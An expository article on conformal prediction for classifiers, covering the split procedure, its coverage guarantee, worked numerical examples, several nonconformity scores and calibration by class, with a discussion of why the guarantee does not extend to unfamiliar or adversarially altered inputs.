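# Conformal prediction for flagging unreliable classifier outputs and detecting adversarial inputs

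## What conformal prediction promises about a classifier

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a measure of reliability to the output of a machine-learning model. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Conformal prediction replaces this single answer with a set of plausible labels, and the user decides in advance how often the set may miss the true one. To build the set, the method compares each new input with labelled examples not used in training. This comparison also gives each label a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the input fits it. When the number is low for every label, the input resembles none of the known classes. Many researchers have therefore used conformal prediction to flag unfamiliar inputs and inputs that someone has tampered with, but the method's mathematical guarantee does not fully cover this use.

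Conformal prediction addresses the practical problem that an ordinary classifier outputs a class for any input. A neural network for images usually ends in a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one, with one number per class. People read these numbers as probabilities and take the class with the largest as the answer. But softmax doesn't ensure that the probabilities are accurate, and the largest can be close to 1 when the answer is wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) warns that softmax outputs may be arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy.

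Other classifiers have the same fault. In *Ensemble learning with Conformal Predictors*, Pereira, Guerreiro and colleagues (2018) used Naive Bayes to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats a patient's test results as independent of one another within each diagnosis. Its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so almost every prediction, right or wrong, exceeded the researchers' thresholds, which ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

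### Unfamiliar inputs and altered inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a source other than the one that produced the training and calibration data. Suppose a developer trains a network on handwritten digits and a user then shows it the letter B. The network has no output for "none of these", and its softmax numbers must add up to one across the ten digits, so all of the probability goes to wrong answers, and most of it may well go to 8. In practice, such inputs can arise without anyone intending harm, for example when a scan comes from a new model of scanner or shows a disease that was absent from the hospital's records when the developer collected the data.

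An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker with access to the network can compute its gradients, which give, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the output for a chosen wrong class. Thousands of these tiny changes together can change the classifier's answer without a person seeing any difference in the picture. Researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm (for instance, the largest change to any single pixel). Unlike the letter B, an adversarial example is chosen to fool the classifier, and the attacker can aim for a wrong answer with a high softmax probability, so a low probability is a poor warning sign for attacks.

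### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction grew out of Andrey Kolmogorov's attempt to define what makes a finite sequence random. Vladimir Vovk, who co-invented the method, studied under Kolmogorov in Moscow. Angelopoulos and Bates trace the method to an idea from Kolmogorov's theory. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, a very short program can pick out the 1 because it is atypical, but a program that picks out a particular zero has to state its position. A measure of how far an element stands out from the rest later became the nonconformity score.

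The first published version is Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (1998, put online in 2013). It builds on the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples, called support vectors. The method assigns the new example each of the two possible labels in turn, refits the machine each time, and checks whether the new example has become a support vector. If it has, and few other examples are support vectors, the new example stands out under that label, which counts as evidence against the label.

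Gammerman and colleagues tested the idea on telling 2s from 7s in postal digits, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. Their own prediction rule made five errors and left one case undecided, while the plain support-vector machine made one error. So they kept the support-vector machine's predictions and used their method only to attach a level of confidence to them, which is still how people use conformal prediction. They also reported a quantity called "possibility", which was small when the new example looked odd under both labels. They found that predictions on such examples were typically very poor, and this use of possibility was an early form of the alarm that later authors built.

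The statistician Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003. It is unrelated to the conformal maps of complex analysis, which preserve angles.

The original method, called full or transductive conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate label of every new input, which is infeasible for a large neural network. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou and colleagues introduced a faster version that trains the model only once. Statisticians call it split conformal prediction, and the older literature calls it inductive conformal prediction. It leaves less data for training, because the examples used for calibration cannot also be used to train the model. Most people today use the split version.

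### The split procedure

The procedure needs a classifier, a pile of labelled examples and a significance level α, the error rate the user accepts.

1. Divide the labelled examples into two parts. Train the classifier on one part and leave the other alone. The part left alone is the calibration set, and it has n examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 500.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly input x with label y fits the labelled examples. Higher means stranger. A simple choice is one minus the softmax probability that the classifier gives to y.
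3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label. This gives n numbers, s₁ to sₙ, which are the yardstick for everything that follows.
4. Take a new input x. For each label y in turn, pretend that y is the true label, compute s(x, y), and find the conformal p-value:

 p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

5. Keep every label whose p-value is above α. These labels form the prediction set.

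The p-value is the share of examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. Counting the new example puts the 1 in the numerator and makes the denominator n + 1, so a p-value is never below 1/(n + 1). A p-value of 0.03 for the label "cat" means that only 3% of examples are at least as strange with their true labels as this input would be if it were a cat.

The formula uses only the order of the scores, so a raw score of 0.7 has no meaning by itself. Shafer and Vovk (2007) note in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that changing all the scores, for example by doubling or squaring them, leaves the prediction sets unchanged as long as it preserves the order. A classifier with inflated probabilities, such as naive Bayes, can therefore still be useful if it ranks examples well. Pereira and colleagues built an ensemble of 50 naive Bayes classifiers and let each one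 vote only when its best label had a conformal p-value above 0.95. The ensemble reached a sensitivity of 0.927 and a specificity of 0.909, but it left many patients without a prediction.

The same prediction set can be found without computing p-values, by comparing each label's score to a threshold. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. A label belongs to the set exactly when its score is no higher than the threshold. If the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, k is larger than n, so there is no threshold and the set has to include every label.

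### Why the set contains the true label often enough

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Its one assumption is that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to come in any order. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) defines this formally as a joint distribution that stays the same under any permutation of the examples' indices. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. If someone empties an urn of coloured balls one by one without putting any back, the draws depend on each other, but every order of the balls is equally likely.

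To prove this, let sₙ₊₁ be the new input's score, computed with its true label. Training finished before the calibration set was used, so the same fixed function scores all n + 1 examples. Because the examples are exchangeable, their scores are too. We assume for now that no two scores are equal, and rank them from strangest to least strange. The new score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1.

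Suppose the true label's score has rank r, so that r − 1 calibration scores are higher. The p-value of the true label is then r/(n + 1). The label drops out of the set only if this p-value is at most α, which means r is at most α(n + 1). The number of such ranks is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, and each has probability 1/(n + 1). The true label therefore drops out with probability at most α, so coverage is at least 1 − α.

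Tied scores do not break the coverage guarantee. The formula counts equal scores as "at least as high", so a tie can only raise a p-value and keep a label in the prediction set. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage is then between 90% and about 90.2%, averaged over possible calibration sets.

The proof uses only the p-value of the true label, so it does not guarantee that wrong labels have low p-values. Low p-values for wrong labels make a prediction set small enough to be useful, and whether they occur depends on the classifier and the score.

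### A worked example

Suppose the score is one minus the softmax probability, α = 0.1, and a calibration set of 19 examples has scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For a new input, the classifier gives its three classes, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03.

The scores are 0.15 for A, 0.88 for B and 0.97 for C. Seventeen calibration scores are at least 0.15, so A's p-value is (1 + 17)/20 = 0.90. Only two, 0.90 and 0.95, are at least 0.88, so B's p-value is (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. No calibration score reaches 0.97, so C gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/20 = 0.05.

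| Label | Softmax probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value | In the set at α = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.15 | yes |
| C | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.05 | no |

The prediction set is {A, B}. The shortcut gives the same set. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest calibration score, which is 0.90. A and B score below it, and C scores above it.

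B stays in the set with a softmax probability of only 0.12 because the classifier is poor. On two of the 19 calibration examples, it gave the true label a probability of 0.10 or less. A user who wants to miss the true label at most one time in ten therefore cannot exclude a label at 0.12. A user willing to accept α = 0.2 could, because the threshold would then be the 16th smallest score, 0.80, and the set would shrink to {A}. At α = 0.04, k is 20, one more than the number of calibration scores, so the set contains all three labels for every input and is uninformative.

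### Credibility and confidence

A user who wants a single answer can take the label with the largest p-value and report its credibility and confidence. Credibility is that largest p-value, and confidence is one minus the second-largest. In the example, the answer is A, with credibility 0.90 and confidence 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

High confidence means that the runner-up label fits badly, but the predicted label may fit badly too. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give an example from a set of postal digits in which the method predicted a 4 for an image of a 6. The p-value was 1.43% for 4 and 1.07% for the runner-up, so the prediction had a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. Anyone who looked only at the confidence would have trusted a wrong answer. The low credibility showed that the image looked strange under every label, including 4. Gammerman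 and Vovk read low credibility as a sign that the test object does not represent the training data, such as a letter shown to a system that has only seen digits.

Shafer and Vovk arrive at credibility differently, using the empty prediction set. As the significance level rises, labels drop out of the set, and credibility is the smallest level at which none is left. They describe it as a novelty absent from earlier work on prediction regions. In their example, the task is to name the species of the last of 25 irises, which come from two species. Its sepal is 6.8 cm long, the longest in the sample. They tried three different scores, using the full version of the method, which compares scores across all 25 flowers. All three picked the correct species, versicolor, with confidence between 92% and 96%. But credibility was 32% with a score based on the nearest neighbours, 8% with one based on each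 species' average sepal length, and 100% with one modelled on a support-vector machine. Credibility measures how odd an input is *according to a particular score*, so it won't reveal an odd input if the score doesn't reflect what makes that input odd.

In the small example with 19 scores, an alarm set to go off at a credibility of 0.05 would never go off, even for letters, noise or attacks. With three classes, the largest softmax probability is always at least one third, so the lowest of the three scores is never above two thirds. Six calibration scores, from 0.70 to 0.95, are higher than that, so credibility cannot fall below 7/20 = 0.35 for any input.

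The coverage theorem limits false alarms. Credibility is the largest p-value among the labels, so it is at least as large as the p-value of the true label, which is at most α with probability at most α. If a user flags every input whose credibility is 0.05 or less, they will flag no more than 5% of ordinary inputs on average. The theorem gives no lower bound on how many bad inputs they will flag.

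### How far the guarantee reaches

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, good or bad, and for any score. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that, once the predictor is fixed, coverage depends on the exchangeability of the scores and not on whether the model is correct. A bad model leads to larger prediction sets instead. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that if the scores were random noise, the set would be a random selection of labels, large enough to include the right one as often as required. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a conformal predictor is good.

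Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 irises and computed a 92% prediction set for each. With the nearest-neighbour score, the set contained the true species 959 times, but 795 of those sets held both species, which made them certain to be right but useless. With the species-average score, the set contained the true species 918 times and held it alone 441 times, compared with 164 for the nearest-neighbour score. Of the 82 errors with the species-average score, 49 were empty sets.

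Since at least one label must be true, an empty set is always wrong. The 92% is therefore the probability, before the data come in, that the procedure will produce a correct set, and it can't be read afterwards as the probability that a particular set is correct.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. A predictor with 90% coverage may cover 99% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results that rule out guaranteeing 90% coverage for every input separately without assumptions about the distribution. A weaker guarantee, for single classes or chosen groups, is attainable.

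Real data can violate the exchangeability assumption, often unintentionally. Royal Holloway, the University of London college where Gammerman and Vovk developed the method, describes a breast-cancer study in which the training samples came from two laboratory plates and the test samples from a third. Technicians recalibrate the mass spectrometer before each plate, so the test samples might differ from the training samples for reasons unrelated to cancer.

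The postal digits show how such a difference can raise the error rate. The last 2,007 of the 9,298 images, the usual test set, differ systematically from the rest. When Shafer and Vovk put all the images in random order, a 95% predictor erred 5% of the time, as it should. In the original order, it erred on 5% of the first 7,291 images and 8% of the last 2,007. Of the 169 errors in that last stretch, 142 were empty sets, so they were visible as they happened. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use conformal prediction as an alarm, but it is an observation about one data set and one score, and the theorem does not imply it.

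An altered input breaks the assumption more thoroughly. The calibration examples came from an ordinary source and nobody chose them for their scores, but an attacker searched for a version of this input that the classifier gets wrong. The possible orders of the examples are therefore no longer equally likely, and the proof fails at the step where the new score is equally likely to hold any rank. Without that step, there is no coverage guarantee and no reason to expect the altered input to have low credibility.

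For instance, suppose the true label of the new input in the 19-score example is A, and an attacker alters the input until the softmax probabilities are 0.005 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.005 for C. The score of B is now 0.01, lower than every calibration score, so its p-value is 20/20 = 1. A and C both score 0.995 and get p-values of 0.05. The prediction set at α = 0.1 is {B}, which is wrong, but its credibility is 1.00 and its confidence is 0.95. Before the attack, when the answer was right, credibility was 0.90 and confidence was 0.85.

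## Choosing a nonconformity score and reading the prediction set

The coverage guarantee holds for every nonconformity score, so coverage can't help a user choose between them. On exchangeable data, measured coverage differs from 1 − α only because of chance or a coding error, and Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, argues that papers comparing scores need not report it. The choice of score affects how many labels the sets contain and which inputs count as unusual. Some scores use the classifier's softmax output, while others compare the input with examples of each class. These two kinds of score can give opposite results for an unfamiliar input.

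### One minus the softmax probability

Write p̂(y|x) for the softmax probability that the classifier gives to label y on input x. The score from the earlier worked example is then

 s(x, y) = 1 − p̂(y|x)

One minus a label's softmax probability is a nonconformity score that recent papers call LAC, after "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", or THR, for "threshold". If q is the threshold from the calibration step, the prediction set contains every label with a softmax probability of at least 1 − q. When the probabilities are correct, no other score gives smaller sets on average at the same coverage.

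This score's weakness is that it uses the same threshold, 1 − q, for every input. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) point out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that the threshold applies equally whether one label has a probability near 1 or all labels are about equally likely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) calls the score non-adaptive because its sets tend to be of similar size however hard the input is.

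Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect using the ResNet-152 network and α = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the network ranked the true class first, the sets averaged 1.5 labels and almost always contained the true one. When it ranked the true class fourth to sixth, the sets averaged 3.0 labels and contained the true one only 23% of the time. When it ranked the true class seventh or lower, coverage was zero.

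### Adaptive prediction sets and their regularised form

Romano and colleagues designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to give hard inputs larger sets. The method goes down the list of labels from the most probable to the least, adding up their probabilities, and stops when the total reaches a threshold. As a nonconformity score, this is

 s(x, y) = (sum of p̂(y′|x) over all labels y′ more probable than y) + u · p̂(y|x)

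Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input. With the softmax probabilities from the earlier example (0.85 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.03 for C) and u = 0.5, the scores are 0.425 for A, 0.85 + 0.06 = 0.91 for B, and 0.97 + 0.015 = 0.985 for C.

If the softmax probabilities were correct, the threshold could be 1 − α. Calibration instead finds the threshold that gives the desired coverage in practice. For instance, prediction sets may have to contain 93% of a network's estimated probability to include the true label 90% of the time.

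APS sets can become very large when there are many classes. A network with 1,000 outputs gives most of them tiny probabilities, and the order of these unlikely labels is largely random. If the true class is deep in this tail for 5% of calibration images, a user who wants 95% coverage needs a threshold high enough to reach it, and the sets for other images then fill up with tail labels too. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore added a penalty for low-ranked labels, which gives regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS):

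 s_RAPS(x, y) = s_APS(x, y) + λ · max(0, r(y) − k)

Here r(y) is the rank of label y, where the most probable label has rank 1, and k is the number of top labels exempt from the penalty. Each rank after the kth adds λ to the score, so setting λ = 0 gives APS. With λ = 0.2 and k = 1, the three scores above become 0.425, 1.11 and 1.385.

On ImageNet with a smaller network, ResNet-50, and α = 0.1, the average set had 12.3 labels with APS, 2.55 with RAPS and 2.05 with one minus softmax. But APS covered hard images better. In the ResNet-152 test, when the network ranked the true class fourth to sixth, APS sets contained it 68% of the time, compared with 23% for one minus softmax. The APS sets for these images had about 32 labels.

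The random number u makes coverage exact in the ideal case where the probabilities are correct and there is no calibration. Boman shows that a calibrated predictor keeps its coverage guarantee if u is a constant, and finds that a small constant consistently gives smaller APS sets than a random draw. Setting u to zero works badly because every top-ranked label then has a score of zero, and these ties can push coverage well above the requested level.

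### Empty sets under softmax scores

With the score 1 − p̂(y|x), label y enters the set when 1 − p̂(y|x) ≤ q, or equivalently when p̂(y|x) ≥ 1 − q. The set is therefore empty exactly when the largest softmax probability is below 1 − q. This happens when the classifier spreads its probability over several labels, so an empty set signals an ambiguous input. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) notes the paradox that an input is most likely to get an empty set when the classifier gives all K classes a probability of 1/K, although the sensible answer would be a set of all K labels.

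If q is below 0.5, a label needs a probability above 0.5 to enter the set, so no set can contain two labels. Ambiguous inputs then get either one label or none. This is typical when the classifier is accurate and α is high. Sets with several labels appear only when q is at least 0.5, which roughly means that α is below the classifier's own error rate. Boman also observes that empty sets are common only when α is higher than it needs to be.

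An input unlike any class can easily get a non-empty prediction set, because its largest softmax probability can still be high. That probability often rises as the input moves away from the boundary between two classes. When this happens, an unusual input far from the boundary gets a single, wrong label with high credibility. A set with one label can therefore mean either that the input is typical of that class or that it belongs to no class.

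Empty sets are even less informative with APS. The top label's score is u · p̂_max, where p̂_max is the largest softmax probability, so the set is empty when u · p̂_max exceeds q. When p̂_max is above q, this happens with probability 1 − q/p̂_max. Romano and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, where the set is empty one time in six purely because of the random draw. This probability grows with p̂_max, so empty sets are most common for the inputs with the highest softmax probabilities. RAPS behaves in the same way because its penalty is the same for every top-ranked label.

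Fixing u removes the randomness, but the top label's score still rises with p̂_max, so the inputs with the highest softmax probabilities get the lowest credibility. With APS and RAPS, only the number of labels in the set is informative. A large set means the classifier has spread its probability widely.

### The density of each class

Bayes' theorem shows why a softmax probability can hide an unfamiliar input:

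 p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

Softmax estimates the left side, the probability of label y given the input x. On the right, p(x|y) is the density of class y at x, or how common inputs like x are within that class. The term p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how common such inputs are overall. Dividing by p(x) removes the information about how unusual the input is.

Suppose someone gives an X-ray to a classifier trained only on equal numbers of cat and dog images. The density p(x|y) at this input might be 10⁻¹² for cats and 10⁻¹⁵ for dogs. Both are tiny, but the first is a thousand times the second, so p(cat|x) is 0.999. The probabilities p(y|x) must add up to one over the classes, even when p(x|y) is low for every class.

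Hechtlinger and colleagues use the density as the score:

 s(x, y) = −p̂(x|y)

Here p̂(x|y) is estimated from the training examples of class y. Typical densities differ between classes, so the method calibrates each class separately, comparing the new input only with held-out examples of the label under test. Each class then has its own region of acceptable inputs. These regions can overlap, and together they leave most of the input space uncovered.

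An empty set now means that the input resembles no class, a single label means that it resembles one, and several labels mean that it lies where classes overlap. Hechtlinger and colleagues treat an empty set as the answer "I don't know", whereas earlier authors had tried to avoid empty sets. They also tested this approach on adversarial inputs. Some ordinary inputs also get empty sets, at an average rate of at most α.

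Estimating the density of raw photographs is very difficult, so Hechtlinger and colleagues removed the last layer of a trained network and used the 2,048 numbers that the layer below produces for each image. Density estimates are unreliable even in 2,048 dimensions, but the p-values depend only on the order of the densities.

The method is also less accurate at telling classes apart, because it estimates each density from one class alone and ignores what distinguishes that class from its neighbours. Picking the class with the highest density gave the right answer for 72.1% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 79% for the network that supplied the features. One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the other classes' densities from p̂(x|y), which sharpens the boundaries. However, keeping the classes separate lets a user add or remove one without retraining the others.

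### Distances between internal features

A cheaper alternative to a density is a distance between features, the numbers that a layer inside the network produces for an input. Inputs that the network processes similarly have similar features. If f(x) stands for the features of x, and m(y) for the average features of class y, one such score is

 s(x, y) = distance between f(x) and m(y)

An empty set means the input is far from every class average, and a set with several labels means it is acceptably close to more than one.

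Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, use all the training examples of a class instead of their average:

 s(x, y) = −(sum of exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²) over training examples xᵢ with label y)

A training example with nearly the same features as x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The network also computes the probability of label y by dividing this sum by the total over all classes. As in Bayes' theorem, the division removes the information about how far x is from all the training examples, so the score uses the undivided sum.

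They evaluated the score on Covertype, a data set for predicting forest type from 54 terrain measurements. They trained on six of the seven classes and then tested the networks on the seventh. An ordinary softmax network and their own network both assigned almost all of these inputs to spruce and fir, but the average credibility was 0.9 with a softmax score and 0.2 with the distance score. Ordinary inputs have an average credibility of about 0.5, so the unknown forest type looked more typical than a known one under the softmax score.

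The softmax and distance scores differed less in other experiments. When Card and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, both scores gave most digits low credibility, though the distance score gave values closer to zero. The two scores gave similar results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on other small photographs. A softmax score can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs, depending on where they fall relative to the boundaries between classes.

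Some distance scores have the same flaw as softmax. The nearest-neighbour score that Shafer and Vovk used for irises divides the distance to the nearest example of the same class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. Because only the ratio counts, an input at distances of 50 and 100 gets the same score, 0.5, as one at distances of 1 and 2. This may partly explain why the iris with the longest sepal looked less strange under this score than under the distance to the species average. A score used for an alarm should keep the distance itself or compare the labels of neighbours across several layers, as the detector Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does.

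### Three inputs under two scores

A softmax score and a density score can differ even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose a botanist identifies two equally common plant species by leaf length. The lengths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 cm, centred on 5 cm for species A and 8 cm for species B. The classifier's probabilities and the density estimates are exactly right, and the calibration set is very large. The botanist then measures a leaf of 4.5 cm, which is ordinary for A; a leaf of 6.5 cm, halfway between the species; and a leaf of 12.5 cm, from a species the classifier doesn't know.

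| Leaf | Softmax probabilities (A, B) | Score | p-values (A, B) | Set at α = 0.1 | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 cm, ordinary | 0.998, 0.002 | one minus softmax | 0.69, 0.00 | {A} | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| | | density | 0.62, 0.00 | {A} | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 6.5 cm, ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50 | one minus softmax | 0.07, 0.07 | empty | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| | | density | 0.13, 0.13 | {A, B} | 0.13 | 0.87 |
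| 12.5 cm, unlike either | 0.00, 1.00 | one minus softmax | 0.00, 1.00 | {B} | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | | density | 0.00, 0.00 | empty | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The softmax threshold q is 0.34 in this example, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.66 to be included in the prediction set. Neither label reaches 0.66 for the 6.5 cm leaf. B easily reaches it for the 12.5 cm leaf, because B becomes more probable relative to A as leaf length increases. Nearly every real B leaf is shorter and so has a higher softmax score, which is why the p-value for B is 1.00. The density score instead measures how far the leaf's length is from 8 cm, the centre for B. Fewer than one B leaf in 100,000 is as far from the centre, so the p-value is almost zero.

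The empty set for the 6.5 cm leaf depends on α. The classifier alone misclassifies 6.7% of leaves. If the botanist sets α to 0.05, below this error rate, the softmax set for the 6.5 cm leaf becomes {A, B}. The 12.5 cm leaf still gets {B} from the softmax score and an empty set from the density score.

Set size, confidence and credibility also flag different leaves. If the botanist checks every set with two or more labels, they will find the 6.5 cm leaf with the density score, but they will miss the 12.5 cm leaf with either score. Checking for low confidence also misses the 12.5 cm leaf, because species A fits it so badly that confidence is 1.00 under both scores. Only low credibility can reveal that leaf, and only with the density score. With softmax, the ambiguous leaf has the lowest credibility.

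### Set sizes on ImageNet

Boman compared scores on ImageNet with 40,000 calibration and 10,000 test images. The measure was the average number of labels per set, averaged again over many values of α from 0.001 to the network's error rate. The smallest values of α require very large sets, so these averages are higher than the average set sizes at α = 0.1. The table gives the median over 100 random splits for ResNet-50, which is right on 76% of images, and for ViT-B16, which has a different design and is right on 81%.

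| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the softmax output to the label | 8.46 | 8.93 |
| Distance from the softmax output to the class average | 8.53 | 6.88 |
| APS | 15.5 | 25.8 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 11.4 |
| SAPS | 9.60 | 11.1 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 8.39 |

The distance to the label is closely related to one minus softmax. SAPS is a variant of RAPS that keeps only the largest probability and uses ranks for the other labels. The fast-gradient score estimates how far an input's features would have to move for the network to give the label a probability of one.

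The simple distance to the label gave smaller sets than APS, RAPS and SAPS on both networks, so a more elaborate softmax score does not necessarily reduce set size. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the distance to the class average in ResNet-50's feature space gave sets averaging 2.78 labels, compared with 5.57 for the distance to the label. But Card and colleagues found their feature-distance score slightly worse than softmax on ordinary pictures of clothing, with a few more sets that were empty or had several labels. A feature-distance score therefore doesn't always make the sets larger, but users have to measure its effect on their own data.

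All of Boman's test images belonged to known classes, so small sets in this comparison are not evidence that a score can detect images from unknown classes. The class-average score in the table measures distances between softmax outputs, so an unfamiliar input with a confident softmax output would get an ordinary score.

### Matching the score to the task

A softmax-based score suits a user who needs to tell similar classes apart and expects inputs only from those classes. One minus the softmax probability is a good starting point when small sets matter most, while APS or lightly penalised RAPS is a better one when hard inputs need better coverage. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a score based on density or feature distance, which can be high for every class at once.

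Someone who needs both a prediction set and an alarm can calibrate two scores on the same examples, softmax for the set and density for the alarm. If each has a significance level of 0.05, the probability that an ordinary input either triggers the alarm or gets a set without its true label is at most 10%.

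## Calibrating the predictor and checking where its coverage holds

The threshold comes from the calibration set, whichever score the user picks. The coverage guarantee averages over the calibration sets the user might have drawn, but a working classifier uses only one. The guarantee also averages over classes, so it can hold even when one class has low coverage. It assumes that the calibration examples resemble later inputs, and this assumption can fail even if nobody attacks the classifier.

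### How many examples to hold back

With one fixed calibration set, the coverage that a user would measure on an endless supply of fresh examples lies somewhat above or below 1 − α. If the examples are independent draws and no two scores are equal, this coverage follows a beta distribution, a type of curve on the interval from 0 to 1:

 coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down

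For each of the n calibration scores, the share of ordinary examples that score lower is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the (n + 1 − l)-th smallest score, so coverage is the (n + 1 − l)-th smallest of these shares, which is why it has the beta distribution above.

With n = 100 and α = 0.1, l is 10 and coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With n = 1,000, the distribution is Beta(901, 100) and the standard deviation is just under 1 point. About 96% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, as *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) notes. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes. They also suggest 500, which gives a standard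 deviation of 1.3 points.

A user who wants more assurance can calibrate at a stricter level, which makes the prediction sets larger. Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that lowering α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) gives the original coverage for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the reduction is 0.039, so a user who wants 90% coverage calibrates at α = 0.061 instead of 0.1. This formula is crude, and an exact binomial calculation allows α to be about 0.085.

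The size of the calibration set also affects an alarm, because the limit on false alarms rises when coverage falls. With 100 calibration examples, a nominal limit of 10% may be 15% in practice.

### Coverage by class

Coverage can differ greatly between classes. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, ran standard split conformal prediction on 50,000 ImageNet images and measured 89.8% coverage against a target of 90%. The prediction sets contained the true label for 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

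Class-conditional calibration, which Hechtlinger and colleagues used with their density score, corrects this by computing each label's p-value within its own class:

 p(y) = (1 + number of class-y calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n_y + 1)

Here n_y is the number of calibration examples in class y. The earlier proof then applies within each class, so every class has coverage of at least 1 − α. Mondrian conformal prediction generalizes this to any grouping, such as by age band or hospital, that the user fixes before looking at the calibration data.

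Vovk compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages. He used 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over eight random splits. With a single threshold and α = 0.05, the prediction sets missed the true label for 9.06% of spam and 3.64% of legitimate email. With a threshold for each class, the error rates were 5.15% and 5.10%, and the share of sets containing both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

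Two classes and 999 calibration examples make an easy case. A class with fewer than 1/α − 1 calibration examples (nine at α = 0.1) has no finite threshold, so every prediction set includes it. For a class with ten examples, coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution and has an 11% chance of being below 80%. Ding and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, using one minus softmax as the score. The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and 90%.

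| Calibration examples per class, on average | One threshold: gap, set size | One per class: gap, set size | One per cluster: gap, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 7.7 points, 354.4 labels | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.4 points, 23.0 labels | 3.9 points, 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 labels | 3.4 points, 5.1 labels | 3.1 points, 2.6 labels |
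| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |

The last column shows Ding and colleagues' compromise, which uses part of the calibration data to group classes with similar score distributions and the rest to compute one threshold for each group. Classes with too few examples to place in a group use the common threshold. The coverage guarantee holds for each group as a whole, but coverage for a single class can fall below the target by as much as the score distributions within its group differ. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, group thresholds at around 20 to 75 examples per class, and a threshold for each class once the rarest has about 100. Vovk also advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples.

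Many collections never reach those numbers, because training uses up most examples of the rare classes. *Predicted Class Correction* reports that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a plant photograph collection. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) found that a single threshold on these photographs gave sets of 1.57 labels on average, but for 421 of the 1,081 species the sets included the correct label less than half the time. Using a separate threshold for each species left none below half but gave sets of 780 labels. Dividing each softmax probability by the species' frequency before applying a single threshold gave sets of 2.57 labels and left 180 species below half.

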